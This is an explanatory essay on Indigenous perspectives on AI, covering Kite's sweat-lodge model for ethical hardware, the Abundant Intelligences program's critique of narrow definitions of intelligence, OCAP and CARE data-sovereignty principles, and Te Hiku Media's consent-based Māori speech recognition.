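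The sixth guideline is *ethical design of the extended stack*. Engineers call the layers of hardware and software in a system its stack. The group extends the term to include how people extract materials and energy from the earth and how these return to it. A developer would need to know where every component came from, what powers the system and what will happen to it after use. Auditors could examine records of all this, but the guideline's core ethic is "do-no-harm", which, read strictly, would rule out any computer built from newly mined metal.

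The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covers much of the same ground as this guideline. It asks developers to minimize the effect of hardware on ecosystems from extraction to disposal, and to make AI compatible with acceptable working conditions throughout. An auditor could use the "minimize" standard to rank two computers, but both would fail a strict ban on harm. The advantage of the stricter wording is that a company cannot satisfy it by being slightly better than its competitors.

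### From sweat lodge to computer

Kite develops the idea of the extended stack in *How to Build Anything Ethically*. She argues that nobody can make AI ethically until its physical components are ethical, so she begins with hardware. Her model is the Lakota sweat lodge, a willow structure where people gather for purification, prayer and medicine. The comparison draws on her family's teachings, and she wrote it with her cousin Corey Stover and her aunt Melita Stover Janis, with notes from the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan.

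Kite explains that Lakota people talk about ethical protocols as a "Good Way." It involves planning seven generations ahead, and she extends this to seven generations of AI. She asks readers to consider at what point they begin to respect materials, objects or non-humans, but she does not ask them to think of a computer as sacred.

Kite lists eleven stages and, separately, eleven questions. The lists do not match exactly, so some stages below have two questions, two stages share a question, and one stage has none.

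| Stage | Sweat lodge | Computer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticing | The builder first tends the fire for someone else | Builders study with experts in computing, ethics and mining | Who are the elders and knowledge keepers? |
| Identifying need | People need a place for purification, prayer or medicine | Builders explain why they need a device | None |
| Identifying stakeholders | Stone spirits, plants, animals, humans and other spirits | Raw materials, their environment, and everyone who supplies, transports, builds or uses the device | Whom does this affect, human and non-human, past, present and future? |
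| Identifying raw materials | Builders give tobacco or hair in return for what they take | Builders offer fair wages and repair the earth | What does the process need? How does compensation reach stakeholders, and how does it affect them? |
| Constructing | Builders pray each time they cross and tie the willow poles | The circuit layout carries meaning as well as function | Which methods are ethical? |
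| Preparing internal components | Fire Keepers gather wood and lay the fire | Builders take special care with the processor and memory | How should people prepare the parts? |
| Waking up | Singers ask the spirits of the rocks for help | The programmer starts the software | How can people run this ethically? |
| Algorithm | Songs do the most complex work | Training data, code and interfaces work together | The same question |
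| Transformation | Rocks, fire, water and air create steam | Electric current becomes information that people can sense | What changes? |
| Announcement | A feast honours the object's spirit | Builders name the device and announce it to stakeholders | How can people finish the process transparently? |
| Death cycle | Builders reuse the materials, burn them or return them to the earth | Makers plan for repair, reuse and recycling | How can people manage its use ethically? How can they end it ethically? |

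Kite proposes eight "streams" of protocol for a complete AI. They cover matters such as the physical device, data collection, software architecture and oversight.

A neodymium magnet shows how the stages might apply, though Cordes does not follow a single part through all of them. She notes that companies mine neodymium, a rare earth element, for computer hard drives, where magnets help move the arm that reads the data.

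Before ordering a drive, the builders would consult people who understand mining and explain why a used drive would not meet their needs. They would then list everyone and everything the magnet affects, from the ore, land and water at the mine to the factory workers and eventual users, and ask what each receives in return. Kite starts with fair wages for people and asks builders to restore the earth to a healthy state for non-humans. She also wants builders to ask how compensation affects those who receive it. Paying one landowner might set neighbours against each other, so the builders would need to follow what happens after they pay.

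Corey Stover applies a stricter test. He does not want people to take anything that "can't be replaced in a reasonable amount of time", and he would rather look elsewhere than wipe out a whole family of willows. Neodymium does not grow back as willow does, so newly mined metal fails his test however well the company pays. Kite's long-term aim is consistent with this. She wants research into devices that use no new materials and eventually need no mining, and her rules on compensation would apply until then.

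During assembly, the builders would offer tobacco at each step and arrange the parts with care. They would then start the computer, name it and announce it to the stakeholders, including people near the mine. The announcement would be difficult today because metal passes through refiners and magnet factories before it reaches a drive. The builders would need a record of the whole supply chain to know whom to tell.

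Under Kite's protocol, the makers of a hard drive would still be responsible for it after it failed, and they would have designed it so that someone could repair it or reuse the magnet. Many data centres shred old drives to protect the data, which makes the magnets hard to recover. Wiping a drive and keeping it whole would fit Kite's approach better, but a community that had stored sacred recordings on it might still prefer to have it shredded.

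An auditor could verify the wages, the source of the metal and what happened to the drive, but knowledge keepers would have to judge whether the offerings took place in a Good Way. A company that copied the ceremony without Lakota partners would be misusing Indigenous knowledge in the way the workshop organizers feared.

The comparison is weakest on control over materials. Lodge builders can gather their own willow, while a computer maker buys parts from companies it may never visit. Kite acknowledges that some of her ideas are not yet possible, others need investment, and some would require technology companies to change radically.

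Kite has continued to use the method. ArtReview's *Kite When Dreams Become Datasets* calls the essay the best outline of her commitment to Indigenous research protocols. The article also describes a performance in which she uses her body and braids to create a "Lakȟóta dataset" for software. For another work, she borrowed a framework for building collective truth from her grandfather's sweat lodge ceremonies, according to Serpentine Galleries' *Everything I Say Is True*. An invitation in O'Gorman's *Suzanne Kite* (2023) shows that she was still teaching the sweat lodge example in November 2023.

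Kite also directs the Wíhaŋble S'a Center for Indigenous AI at Bard College, according to CCS Bard's *Suzanne Kite*. Three business students there are researching how much AI and data storage harm the environment, which Chronogram reports is remarkably hard to calculate. Anyone applying Kite's questions about compensation would need these figures. None of these accounts describes a computer built through all eleven stages.

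### Gifts and helpers

Benesiinaabandan imagines a computer made from the body, which would avoid mining. His Octopus Bag Device, set in the far future, would sit between the wearer's teeth and cheek and use the wearer's DNA to store and process information. He writes that this would remove the problem of land-based resources. Because each person's DNA is at some level unique, he also expects the device to offer more security and sovereignty than one kind of computer for everyone. However, relatives share much of their DNA, so the device might expose a family as well as its wearer.

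He explains the device's origin with a story in the style of *adizookaan*, Anishinaabe sacred stories. A boy wants to save his village from a sickness, and an old woman with sharp teeth offers him the cure if he can pin her to the ground. If he fails three times, she will eat him. He loses twice, despite help from a frog and a wolf. Before the third match he drops his knife, arrows and moccasins, then collapses as he reaches her. When he wakes, she has gone and the bag holding the device is around his shoulders.

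The boy never wins by strength or cunning, and the working group interprets the device as a gift from "the great mystery". An engineer would find little direct advice in the story, but it shows how Anishinaabe people could fit AI into the stories they already tell.

In Cordes's essay, people give gifts to AI. She starts from trust and care, core values that the Coquille Nation expresses through actions such as looking after elders and practising potlatch, a tradition of giving. She proposes combining AI with blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter. AI could help a community decide how to spend common funds, and the blockchain would let members trace each decision.

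Cordes argues that people must also trust AI and care for it. She writes that AIs need a healthy "data diet", security, a comfortable temperature and "capacity for fulfillment". She and the artist Kari Noe designed a necklace as an offering to AIs. It is made of dentalium, tusk-shaped shells that are a traditional Coquille currency.

Engineers already meet most of these needs, though they call them by other names, when they clean data, secure servers and keep them cool. Cordes adds that developers should pay the people who provide data, should not assume that more data is better, and should leave out facts such as race or weight when an AI assesses loan applications. A reviewer could check these points without deciding whether an AI can want anything, but Cordes does not explain how anyone would recognise fulfillment in a machine. She acknowledges that people project onto AI what they believe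 to be uniquely human.

One workshop theme was AI as *skabe*, a helper at Anishinaabe ceremonies who is unobtrusive but has the community's respect. The working group places this role between *Blade Runner*, its example of AI as a slave, and *Terminator*, its example of AI as a tyrant. Anishinaabe participants said that people would have obligations to such a helper in return. A developer might apply this idea by building a system that stays in the background and supports what people are already doing together. The workshop notes record a related fear that elders might end up talking only to non-human surrogates.

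A human helper can leave, which is part of what separates help from servitude. Brown's eel can refuse a player who ignores protocol, but only because she designed it to. Cordes explains how people might care for a helper, but not what they should do if it does not want the job. For now, the difference between a *skabe* and a slave would depend mostly on how people behave.

### When the guidelines conflict

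Two of the guidelines conflict over the old hard drive. Respect for a community's control of its data might favour shredding it, while care for the extended stack favours reusing it. The text gives no way to choose between them, because it says the list has "no hierarchy". A developer could therefore cite whichever guideline supported a decision already made.

Montréal Declaration Responsible AI says in almost the same words that its principles are not ranked. But it adds that circumstances can give one principle more weight than another, and that each principle generally limits how far the others apply. These additions would not settle the case of the hard drive, but they mean that a developer should weigh the principles against each other. The working group included no equivalent.

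Under individual guidelines, systems must be accountable to Indigenous communities "first and foremost", and avoiding harm is the core ethic for the stack. Neither priority determines which guideline should prevail over another.

The best answer to the objection is that the guidelines, labelled "v.1" in their title, are a starting point. The working group expects specific nations and communities to modify them and hopes that communities will use them to develop their own. Each community would then do the ranking itself. The Coquille Nation, for example, could decide through its own institutions whether trust and care called for shredding the drive. If the working group had fixed the order in advance, it would have taken that decision away from the people it wanted to put in charge. Abdilla and colleagues' project, one example of local development, brought together a group of Indigenous people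 in Australia to take insights from the workshops further.

This answer works well when one community controls a system and bears its effects. It works less well for the magnet, which connects the drive's users with people living beside a mine. The guideline on accountability puts the users' community first, while the guideline on the extended stack forbids harm to the people at the mine. Each community could write its own guidelines, follow them and still disagree with the other.

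The working group's open questions include the related problem of how to cooperate on shared values while each community works with its own. Kite's protocol would count the people at the mine as stakeholders and include the question of what they receive in return. It does not specify who decides if those people want the metal to stay in the ground.

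## The proposal to widen what counts as intelligence

The working group's guidelines cover how people should build AI, while *Abundant intelligences* examines what AI researchers think they are building. Lewis wrote the paper with Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez, a postdoctoral fellow with the program, and *AI & Society* published it online in October 2024 and in print in 2025. The three claim that AI has an epistemology problem rather than an ethics problem. In their view, its makers understand knowledge and intelligence too narrowly, which is partly why AI systems are biased.

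Lewis told The Eastern Door that the paper came out of the program's successful funding application. It sets out a plan and the reasons for it, and reports no experiments.

### How a narrow idea could produce bias

Lewis and colleagues think engineers build computer systems on the assumptions that the user is an individual who puts her own wellbeing first, that culture is a by-product of human life, that an engineer can lift a text out of its context without losing anything important, and that only rational, instrumental thinking produces useful knowledge. They trace these assumptions partly to Descartes's separation of mind from body and to the habit of forcing experience into a form that computers can process. They argue that engineers who think this way overlook trust, care and community, which are fundamental to how intelligence works.

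Lewis and colleagues' main example is a 2007 definition by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Lewis and colleagues credit the definition with making intelligence depend on how an agent deals with its surroundings, but they object that it treats intelligence as the property of one self-contained agent. In their view, an agent enters an existing web of relations, and a community negotiates which actions count as intelligent.

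Suppose a program's irrigation advice raises a farmer's yields, but her neighbours downstream lose their water and think the advice foolish. On Legg and Hutter's definition, the program is intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goal. Lewis and colleagues would want to count the neighbours' judgment too. The definition also refers to a "wide range" of environments, so a program that worked superbly in one valley and failed everywhere else would rate below one that worked passably in most places. Anyone who believes that knowledge grows out of particular territories has reason to question that ranking.

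Lewis goes further in *Indigenous-Led AI*, an article by the New Frontiers in Research Fund, the Canadian government fund that pays for most of the program. He says AI researchers reduce intelligence to "a rational, goal-seeking, self-serving agent", and that "all of our cultures" would consider such a person selfish, foolish and unintelligent. The claim about "all of our cultures" is sweeping for someone who usually insists that Indigenous peoples think differently from one another. The definition also does not require self-interest, so an agent whose goal is to feed its neighbours could score very highly on it.

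Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligent". An engineer could agree that a selfish machine is unwise and still call it intelligent. Lewis and colleagues would not consider that wording harmless, because they think people have used the word to decide who deserves power.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a narrow definition of intelligence leads to biased systems. One of the bias studies that Lewis and colleagues cite, a 2017 paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, found human-like biases in what a program had learned from ordinary text. That suggests a simpler cause, since a program trained on prejudiced writing will pick up prejudice whatever its makers believe about intelligence.

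Lewis answers that prejudiced data themselves have a deeper cause. In *Future Imaginaries of Abundant Intelligences*, a 2023 IxDA talk to interaction designers, he called persistent bias a symptom of allegiance to frameworks that picture the knower as a selfish individual. If he is right, cleaning the data treats only the symptom, and the bias will return in another form. Neither the talk's abstract nor the 2024 paper offers a test that could distinguish his explanation from the simpler one.

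His argument is stronger when the data are accurate but the system has the wrong purpose. Lewis and colleagues criticize farming software for concentrating on extractive productivity. If designers scored a tool only on this year's crop, it would recommend wearing out the soil even with perfect records of every field in Hawaiʻi, and more data would make it more effective at pursuing that goal. Better data can still fix other failures, such as a speech recognizer's errors on an accent missing from its training data.

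Karim Jerbi, a neuroscientist at the Université de Montréal and an associate member of Mila, a Montreal AI institute and partner in the program, told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that systems will be more robust if they learn from more diverse perspectives and values. His claim is easier to defend than Lewis's because it requires only that varied sources improve a system. An engineer could accept it without changing her view of what intelligence is.

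### The history behind the definition

Lewis and colleagues trace the narrow idea of intelligence through one of Legg and Hutter's sources, a statement by Linda Gottfredson that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 1994. She defined intelligence as a general mental capability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience, among other things. She also wrote that racial groups cluster at different points on the IQ scale, with Black and Hispanic people below white people.

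Gottfredson called this mainstream science. She had sent the statement to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 did not reply. Lewis and colleagues report that only ten of the signatories could be considered experts on measuring intelligence. Twenty, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, which Lewis and colleagues describe as the main source of funding for research meant to prove that Black people are genetically inferior.

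These facts undermine the statement's claim to represent mainstream science. They are less damaging to Legg and Hutter, whose only disclaimer, according to Lewis and colleagues, was that they did not entirely agree with Gottfredson. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the 2007 definition relies heavily on a framework of racial hierarchy, but the definition mentions no races or IQ tests and ranks agents by what they achieve. A person can agree that reasoning and planning are parts of intelligence while rejecting everything Gottfredson wrote about race.

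Lewis and colleagues draw on a broader account by the philosopher Stephen Cave of how people have used the concept of intelligence to justify power. Colonizers used it to defend the destruction of peoples they considered mentally inferior, and eugenicists used intelligence tests to decide who should have children. Lewis and colleagues accept that mainstream psychologists no longer treat intelligence as the force that drives civilizations, but they think racialized and gendered versions of the idea survive among the AI elite, particularly in Silicon Valley.

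The historian Lorraine Daston found that after machines began to do calculations, people stopped regarding calculation as intelligent work. Her example, which does not depend on racism, supports the claim that societies change their idea of intelligence to suit who does which job.

These histories show that the concept of intelligence has often served powerful people. To show that it distorts AI systems now, Lewis and colleagues would need to identify a decision by present-day designers, such as the choice of a training goal or a benchmark, and explain how the inherited idea led to it. They weaken their own case by conceding that defining intelligence does not seem to concern most AI researchers, and that those researchers usually treat arguments about artificial general intelligence, the field that Legg and Hutter's definition belongs to, as esoteric. The second concession matters less than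 it seems to, since some of the largest AI companies openly pursue general intelligence. But the first means that Lewis and colleagues still have to explain how an old definition affects the everyday work of building a system. The history is a good reason to inspect that work for bias, but other studies have to prove that the bias exists.

### Scarcity, abundance and a system's objective

Lewis and colleagues blame much of the harm on what they call a scarcity mindset, which encourages people to extract and exploit. They consider this mindset central to the erasure of Indigenous peoples. Yolgörmez similarly said in Concordia University's *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence* that AI had inherited an emphasis on industry and production.

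Their alternative, abundance, combines reciprocity with regeneration, which means leaving more for future generations than one takes, and generosity, which means sharing with the other beings in a place. They also use "abundant" to describe the variety of ways humans and non-humans act intelligently, which is why the program's name uses the plural.

The word "abundant" can mislead, because the program does not expect unlimited resources. Lewis told Concordia University that the program's datasets are tiny compared to those of large companies because it is committed to using communities' data ethically, while others scrape the internet. A change of mindset also cannot add water to a river, and regeneration is most useful as a rule when a resource could run out.

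The program's goal is technology that is "optimized for abundance rather than scarcity". In machine learning, optimizing means searching for the settings that give the best score on an *objective*, a quantity the designers choose. Lewis and colleagues do not specify an objective for abundance, so the following is one possible reading.

A conventional farming tool might look for the plan with the largest crop this year, less its costs. To add regeneration, its designers could track the organic matter in the soil. To leave more than it takes, farming must remove less organic matter over the year than the land gains, so that the soil holds more the next year. If a hectare gains two tonnes a year, the tool would reject a plan that removes three tonnes and could accept one that removes a single tonne. It would then choose the plan with the largest crop from those that remain.

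The designers would also need to decide how much weight to give the future. Many planning systems discount later rewards. At 5 percent a year, a harvest a century from now is worth less than one percent of the same harvest today, so a tool with that setting would give almost no weight to the great-grandchildren of its users. A firm limit on *H* avoids this problem because it applies every year.

Engineers can already write limits of this kind without a new theory of intelligence. Generosity is harder to specify because someone must decide which beings get a share and how large it should be. Reciprocity may be impossible to express as an objective. Arista's objection to reducing *pono*, or balance, to a single number applies here, because a system that optimizes needs some way to rank its options. The tool could instead discard plans that damage the soil and show the rest to the community,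 whose members would choose according to obligations that the software does not represent.

Lewis and colleagues accuse AI researchers of fetishizing rational goal-seeking. This is in some tension with the phrase "optimized for abundance", since a system optimized for abundance also seeks a goal. Only the goal and who sets it would change, which is a smaller and more practical change than replacing the prevailing idea of intelligence.

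### The grant, the pods and the calendar

Most of the funding for Abundant Intelligences comes from a New Frontiers in Research Fund Transformation grant. The fund reported the amount as more than C$22 million, and The Eastern Door reported almost C$23 million. Abundant Intelligences was one of six large projects to receive such a grant. It also has a partnership grant from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

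Most research is supposed to happen in the pods rather than at Concordia and Massey, the two directing universities. Lewis and colleagues describe four pods and hope to have at least six.

- The Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi pod works from the University of Lethbridge in Alberta and Western University in Ontario, with an advisory board from each people. It wants to build Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories into how AI systems understand the world.
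- The Hawaiian pod, at the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu, is designing tools for decisions about soil. It takes up the idea of ʻĀIna from "Making Kin with the Machines" and combines soil science with Hawaiian knowledge of the land.
- The Aotearoa pod, based in Wellington with Massey as a co-host, starts from the *hapū*, or kinship group. Its members travel to *marae*, the communal spaces of Māori tribes, to hold intensive discussions called *wānanga*.
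- The Wíhaŋble S'a pod, at Kite's center at Bard College, studies Lakota songs and geometric symbols, and how a person who dreams might create things together with AI.

The team comes from 16 Indigenous communities in New Zealand, North America, the Pacific and, unlike the working group, Africa.

The program has three *axes*, or strands of work. All are active for the full six years, but on the program's website Lewis and colleagues give each a two-year period of emphasis.

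| Axis | What the researchers do | Period of emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations | Find ways to join Indigenous knowledge with the frameworks AI researchers use | March 2023 to February 2025 |
| Imaginaries | Hold workshops on possible futures and turn them into speculative designs | March 2025 to February 2027 |
| Intelligences | Apply Indigenous perspectives to technical problems and develop prototypes | March 2027 to February 2029 |

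The program started slowly. After the paper came out, Lewis told The Eastern Door that the team had spent most of the previous year "putting the plumbing in place", which meant hiring staff and writing policies. The program had six people at Concordia at the time. He called the expansion one of the hardest things he had done. The program had planned to use this period to join different kinds of knowledge, and its researchers say that such work depends on trust that takes time to build. Many of them spent about two weeks travelling through New Zealand together that November, partly to get to know one another.

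In late 2026 the program is in its fourth year, the second of two that emphasize Imaginaries. In July it co-hosted the second Indigenous AI Gathering in Montreal, which drew more than 230 people in person and over 600 online, according to Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026). Speakers repeatedly discussed how AI affects people's relations with one another, their lands and future generations, and called for Indigenous-owned infrastructure. In August, Jackson 2bears, the artist who leads the Lethbridge research, spoke about projects from the program and from his own organization, OTEKH, in MUTEK Forum's *Land-Based AI Ecologies, presented by the Indigenous Screen Office* (2026). Some pods therefore have work to show, but the two years devoted mainly to technical problems have not begun.

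### How knowledge holders take part

Lewis and colleagues divide the work on a system into six phases, which can overlap: understand, imagine, formalize, develop, implement and integrate. In the first, researchers listen to community members and knowledge holders, who explain how their practices carry knowledge and what they would want from technology. In the second, communities, artists and scientists imagine together how that knowledge might work with a computer.

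To *formalize* is to turn the knowledge into a structure that a machine can read. Knowledge holders help identify the main concepts and how they relate. For a soil tool, this might mean recording which plants people grow together, what each gives the land and when a field should rest. The team uses these records to develop datasets, models and algorithms, then builds a prototype. It asks knowledge holders and other community members to criticize the prototype, and keeps revising it with their feedback until the system reflects their priorities. Finally, the community makes the technology part of its own practices.

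This gives knowledge holders a say before anyone has chosen a technical approach, which is unusual in software development. The program also promises agreements under which communities keep the rights to their cultural property, benefit from any gains and share executive decisions about how others use it. But Lewis admitted to The Eastern Door that researchers can easily say they will collaborate with an Indigenous community "and then not actually do it". The published method does not mention a right for communities to stop a project at any phase, which would give them the clearest protection.

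Formalizing is the step in the method most like the engineering its proponents criticize. They object that engineers force experience into binary terms, and say that Indigenous knowledge keeps the complexity of lived experience and is often held in songs, dances and stories. A database can record that a field should rest after a certain ceremony, but it will probably leave out much of what the ceremony means to the people who hold it. The later rounds of criticism can catch serious mistakes, but only if knowledge holders feel free to say that some things should not go into the machine.

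Lewis and colleagues worry most that joining Indigenous knowledge to computation may be too difficult, or may not change AI research in the way they think necessary. Even if the attempt fails, they consider it worthwhile because it would show where the limits are. They also expect it to be hard to maintain relationships across so many cultures and institutions, and to reconcile Indigenous authority over knowledge with Western intellectual property law. Many communities distrust universities and companies that ask for their knowledge, which researchers have often taken for the benefit of others.

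Even if the results fall short, Lewis and colleagues expect to leave behind a network of researchers and communities, new models for governing data, and more Indigenous people trained in AI. The program plans a summer school to help with the training. These outcomes would be worthwhile, but they would not show that a wider idea of intelligence produces better AI, because a program could train hundreds of excellent engineers who build conventional systems.

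### Systems that work without a theory of intelligence

An engineer could object that building a capable machine doesn't require the right theory of intelligence. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, then train it further, often using people's judgments of its answers. They do not program Descartes's view of the mind or Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence into the model. The resulting systems write software, translate and talk about grief with some skill. They have learned a good deal about culture from text, although Lewis and colleagues warn of computational worlds that are "incompetent with regard to emotion, sociability, and embodiment".

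This objection most weakens the claim that an inherited definition causes the bias in present systems. If developers do not use the definition, changing it may have no effect. The objection also weakens the prediction that systems built on narrow foundations will be brittle in the real world, since learned systems now handle a very wide range of tasks.

The best reply in the paper is that AI systems are already cultural, even if nobody writes down a theory. Developers choose the training text, the people who judge the answers and the tests that measure progress, and these choices reflect a view of what a good answer is. When developers train a model to please an individual user, they treat the user as an individual whose satisfaction matters most. An explicit definition of intelligence would at least give critics a stated view to dispute.

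The reply works, but it changes the argument by turning the problem into a set of practical choices. Companies make many of these choices for commercial reasons rather than out of loyalty to a philosophical tradition. A developer could revise them one at a time, by recruiting different judges or changing an objective, without deciding what intelligence is.

Lewis and colleagues also reply that much Indigenous knowledge is in practices that no one has written down, or that a community does not want to release. A company will not reach it by collecting more text. Learning from it requires a relationship with the people who hold it, on terms they accept. The resulting datasets are small and require different techniques from those the large companies use. Yolgörmez told Concordia University that one of the program's research questions is how to build a rigorous system from so little data.

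The program could test its larger claim directly in its last two years. Two teams could build soil tools from the same records, one with a conventional objective and the other through the six phases. Farmers and knowledge holders could then judge the advice without knowing which tool produced it. If they preferred the second tool's advice, a third tool, built with the new objective but without the community's involvement, would help show whether the objective alone made the difference.

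## The case for controlling data first, and for refusing AI

Developers would need a community's records before they could build either soil tool. Several Indigenous writers start by asking who controls the records, the software and the machines. Their arguments support the view that a community should secure control before it considers any relationship with AI, which is a stricter order than the one in "Making Kin with the Machines."

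Hēmi Whaanga's essay in the position paper is titled *AI: A New (R)Evolution or the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples?* The question came from Professor Rangi Matamua, who put it to a gathering of cultural and technological experts in New Zealand. The others there wondered how an artificial intelligence could colonize anybody.

Whaanga draws on the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who held that colonizers never fully control a people's economy and politics until they control how those people see themselves. Applying this to language, Whaanga cites an estimate that at least half of the world's languages will face extinction by the end of the century, and asks whether AI will speed up the loss. On this account, AI could help to colonize people without having any intentions, if children learned their language and history mainly from systems that outsiders had trained.

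His example of present-day colonialism is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested millions of Facebook profiles without permission. The firm did this to Facebook users in general, so the example shows little about Indigenous peoples in particular. The argument about language is more specific to them.

Whaanga leaves his question open because he thinks it is too large for one paper. He also reviewed the many codes of AI ethics and found that they rarely discuss Indigenous rights, apart from a report for the Australian Council of Learned Academies. Even Whaanga, who calls AI a possible colonizer, argues for taking part, because he wants Indigenous people to help write global standards.

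### What "ownership" means

The last of the position paper's seven guidelines, *respect and support data sovereignty*, says that Indigenous communities must control how others solicit, collect, analyse and use their data, and decide when to share it and when to protect it. Unlike the guideline on accountability, this one applies to all AI systems. It would therefore cover a bank that trained a lending model on Coquille members' records.

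The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group also calls for a fundamental review of "ownership" and "property". It says these concepts come from non-Indigenous legal orders and may not match how communities want to govern their knowledge. However, a community that declines to call itself an owner gives up a claim that courts readily understand.

Karaitiana Taiuru, who writes about Māori data and AI, criticizes the same legal ideas but wants to keep ownership, with licences that recognize the Māori kind. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021), he says that discussions of Māori data have typically ignored traditional Māori models of property in favour of Eurocentric ones. Shedlock, interviewed for a June 2025 article in the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff, objected specifically to individual ownership, because many people hold a family's or tribe's knowledge at once.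 By his reasoning, a singer could not sell an AI company a song that belongs to her whole tribe, even if she made the recording herself.

### What OCAP and CARE would require of a training dataset

First Nations in Canada set out principles for collective ownership of their data two decades before the Honolulu workshops. In 1998 the steering committee of a First Nations and Inuit health survey adopted the principles of ownership, control and access, and soon added possession. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains that the principles respond to a long history of outsiders studying First Nations without consulting them or returning the results. The Centre describes OCAP as specifically First Nations rather than Indigenous, and each community may interpret it differently. Although Western law does not recognise the concept behind OCAP,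 the Centre registered the name as a trademark after finding that researchers and others were distorting the principles.

The CARE principles have a wider scope. Carroll and colleagues (2020) presented them on behalf of an international network of Indigenous data sovereignty groups, which was concerned about the tension between Indigenous rights and the push for open data and machine learning. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles respond to the open data movement's FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) objects that FAIR makes sharing easier but ignores history and differences in power. Sunawi's glossary entry *CARE Principles* notes that the data covered include languages.

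The last column below is an interpretation of what each principle would mean for a model's training data, because neither set was written as a checklist for AI developers.

| Principle | Meaning | Requirement for a training dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (OCAP) | A community owns its information collectively | The community agrees to the training, as well as each speaker or patient |
| Control (OCAP) | First Nations may seek control of every stage of research | The community has a say in what goes in, who labels it and whether to release the model |
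| Access (OCAP) | First Nations can obtain information about themselves wherever it is | The developer shows the community what it holds |
| Possession (OCAP) | First Nations have physical control of the data | The data stay on servers the community runs, and outsiders work there |
| Collective benefit (CARE) | Indigenous peoples benefit from data about them | The community gets the finished tool or a share of the income |
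| Authority to control (CARE) | Indigenous peoples govern collection, access and use | A developer asks again before using transcription data to clone voices |
| Responsibility (CARE) | People who work with the data support respectful relationships and self-determination | The developer reports on later uses and helps train local staff |
| Ethics (CARE) | Indigenous rights and wellbeing are the main concern throughout | Reviewers look for harm before collection, before release and at retirement |

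Possession matters, even though a contract could allow a company to keep the data under agreed conditions, because training makes mistakes hard to undo. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a model a little at a time, and each example affects many of them. If a community withdraws its recordings, the company can delete the files, but their influence on the model remains. The surest way to remove that influence is to train a new model without the recordings, and that does nothing about copies others already have. A community therefore has far more power before training than after it, which is the best reason to put control first.

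Individual consent also doesn't fully protect a group. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, points out that large technology companies can link data and draw conclusions about whole groups. If enough members of a tribe give a company their health records, the company can make predictions about those who refused.

### Te Hiku Media's Māori speech data

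Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, has put many of these ideas into practice. It belongs to five tribes and began as a radio station in December 1990. For decades its staff recorded interviews, meetings and ceremonies in te reo Māori, the Māori language, often with elders who had spoken it from birth. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) reports that 84 percent of the tribes' members live outside the region, so an online archive was the only way for many of them to hear the local speech.

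Staff digitised thousands of hours of audio and began to transcribe it, but this took so long that they decided to teach computers to do it. With government funding in 2018, they started a project called Kōrero Māori and built an app through which people could contribute their voices. Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, the organization's chief executive, report in their keynote *Indigenous ASR* (2020) that they collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech (recordings matched with text) in ten days. They used it to build what they call the first automatic speech recognizer for te reo Māori.

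Te Hiku Media attributes its success in gathering data partly to the trust it had built with Māori communities over thirty years of local radio. A technology company could copy the app but would not have that trust.

The Spinoff says that the models use only material that people contributed with full consent. Consent is easier to show for the app than for the older recordings, because an elder who gave a radio interview in 1991 is unlikely to have anticipated speech recognition. Te Hiku Media addresses this through *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It sees itself as the caretaker of the recordings rather than their owner, and considers the speakers, their genealogies and their relationships with the station when it decides how to use the recordings. Guardians can make decisions for speakers who have died, but the speakers' descendants have to trust them.

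#### The licence and the refusals

Te Hiku Media wrote this principle into its Kaitiakitanga Licence. Its staff manage the data, and any tools they make from it, according to *tikanga*, or Māori custom. Any benefit must return to the people the data came from. Outsiders can ask to use the tools. Software developers can connect to them through an interface, but Kukutai reports that they must first sign a legally binding agreement. They may not use the interface for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build their own collections of Māori text and speech.

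Te Hiku Media has refused to release its Māori data openly. It argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open-source technology, so a company with more engineers and computers would gain the most from a free dataset. By giving the data away, it writes, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". It does not reject open source in general, and describes the app that collects the recordings as open source.

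Te Hiku Media also declined to depend on the large platforms to store its work. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* explains that people who upload material to Google's services give Google the right to make derivative works, which may include AI models that it sells. Facebook and YouTube could cut off a tribal station's live stream for playing music it had a licence to stream. Te Hiku Media therefore built its own platforms, and in 2021 it released an app that carries every tribal station while each keeps control of its own content. Stations can still use social media to direct people there.

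The licence binds only those who sign it, so it does not cover someone who copies Māori speech from a public website without signing. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence. Digital labels that state a community's conditions for using cultural material are weaker than the licence because they have no legal force, but they help researchers who want to behave well.

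#### The results

Leoni, Steven and colleagues at Te Hiku Media report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (2024) that the word error rate of their speech recognition fell from 27 percent to 10 percent. This rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript.

Over the same period, the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the team adopted a newer model design, so the figures do not show how much each change helped. The team also wrote its own test. Scoop (2024), an article on Jones's criticism of global technology companies, gives the tools' accuracy as 92 percent and calls it the best in the world. But that single number covers transcription, pronunciation feedback and synthetic speech, which engineers measure in different ways.

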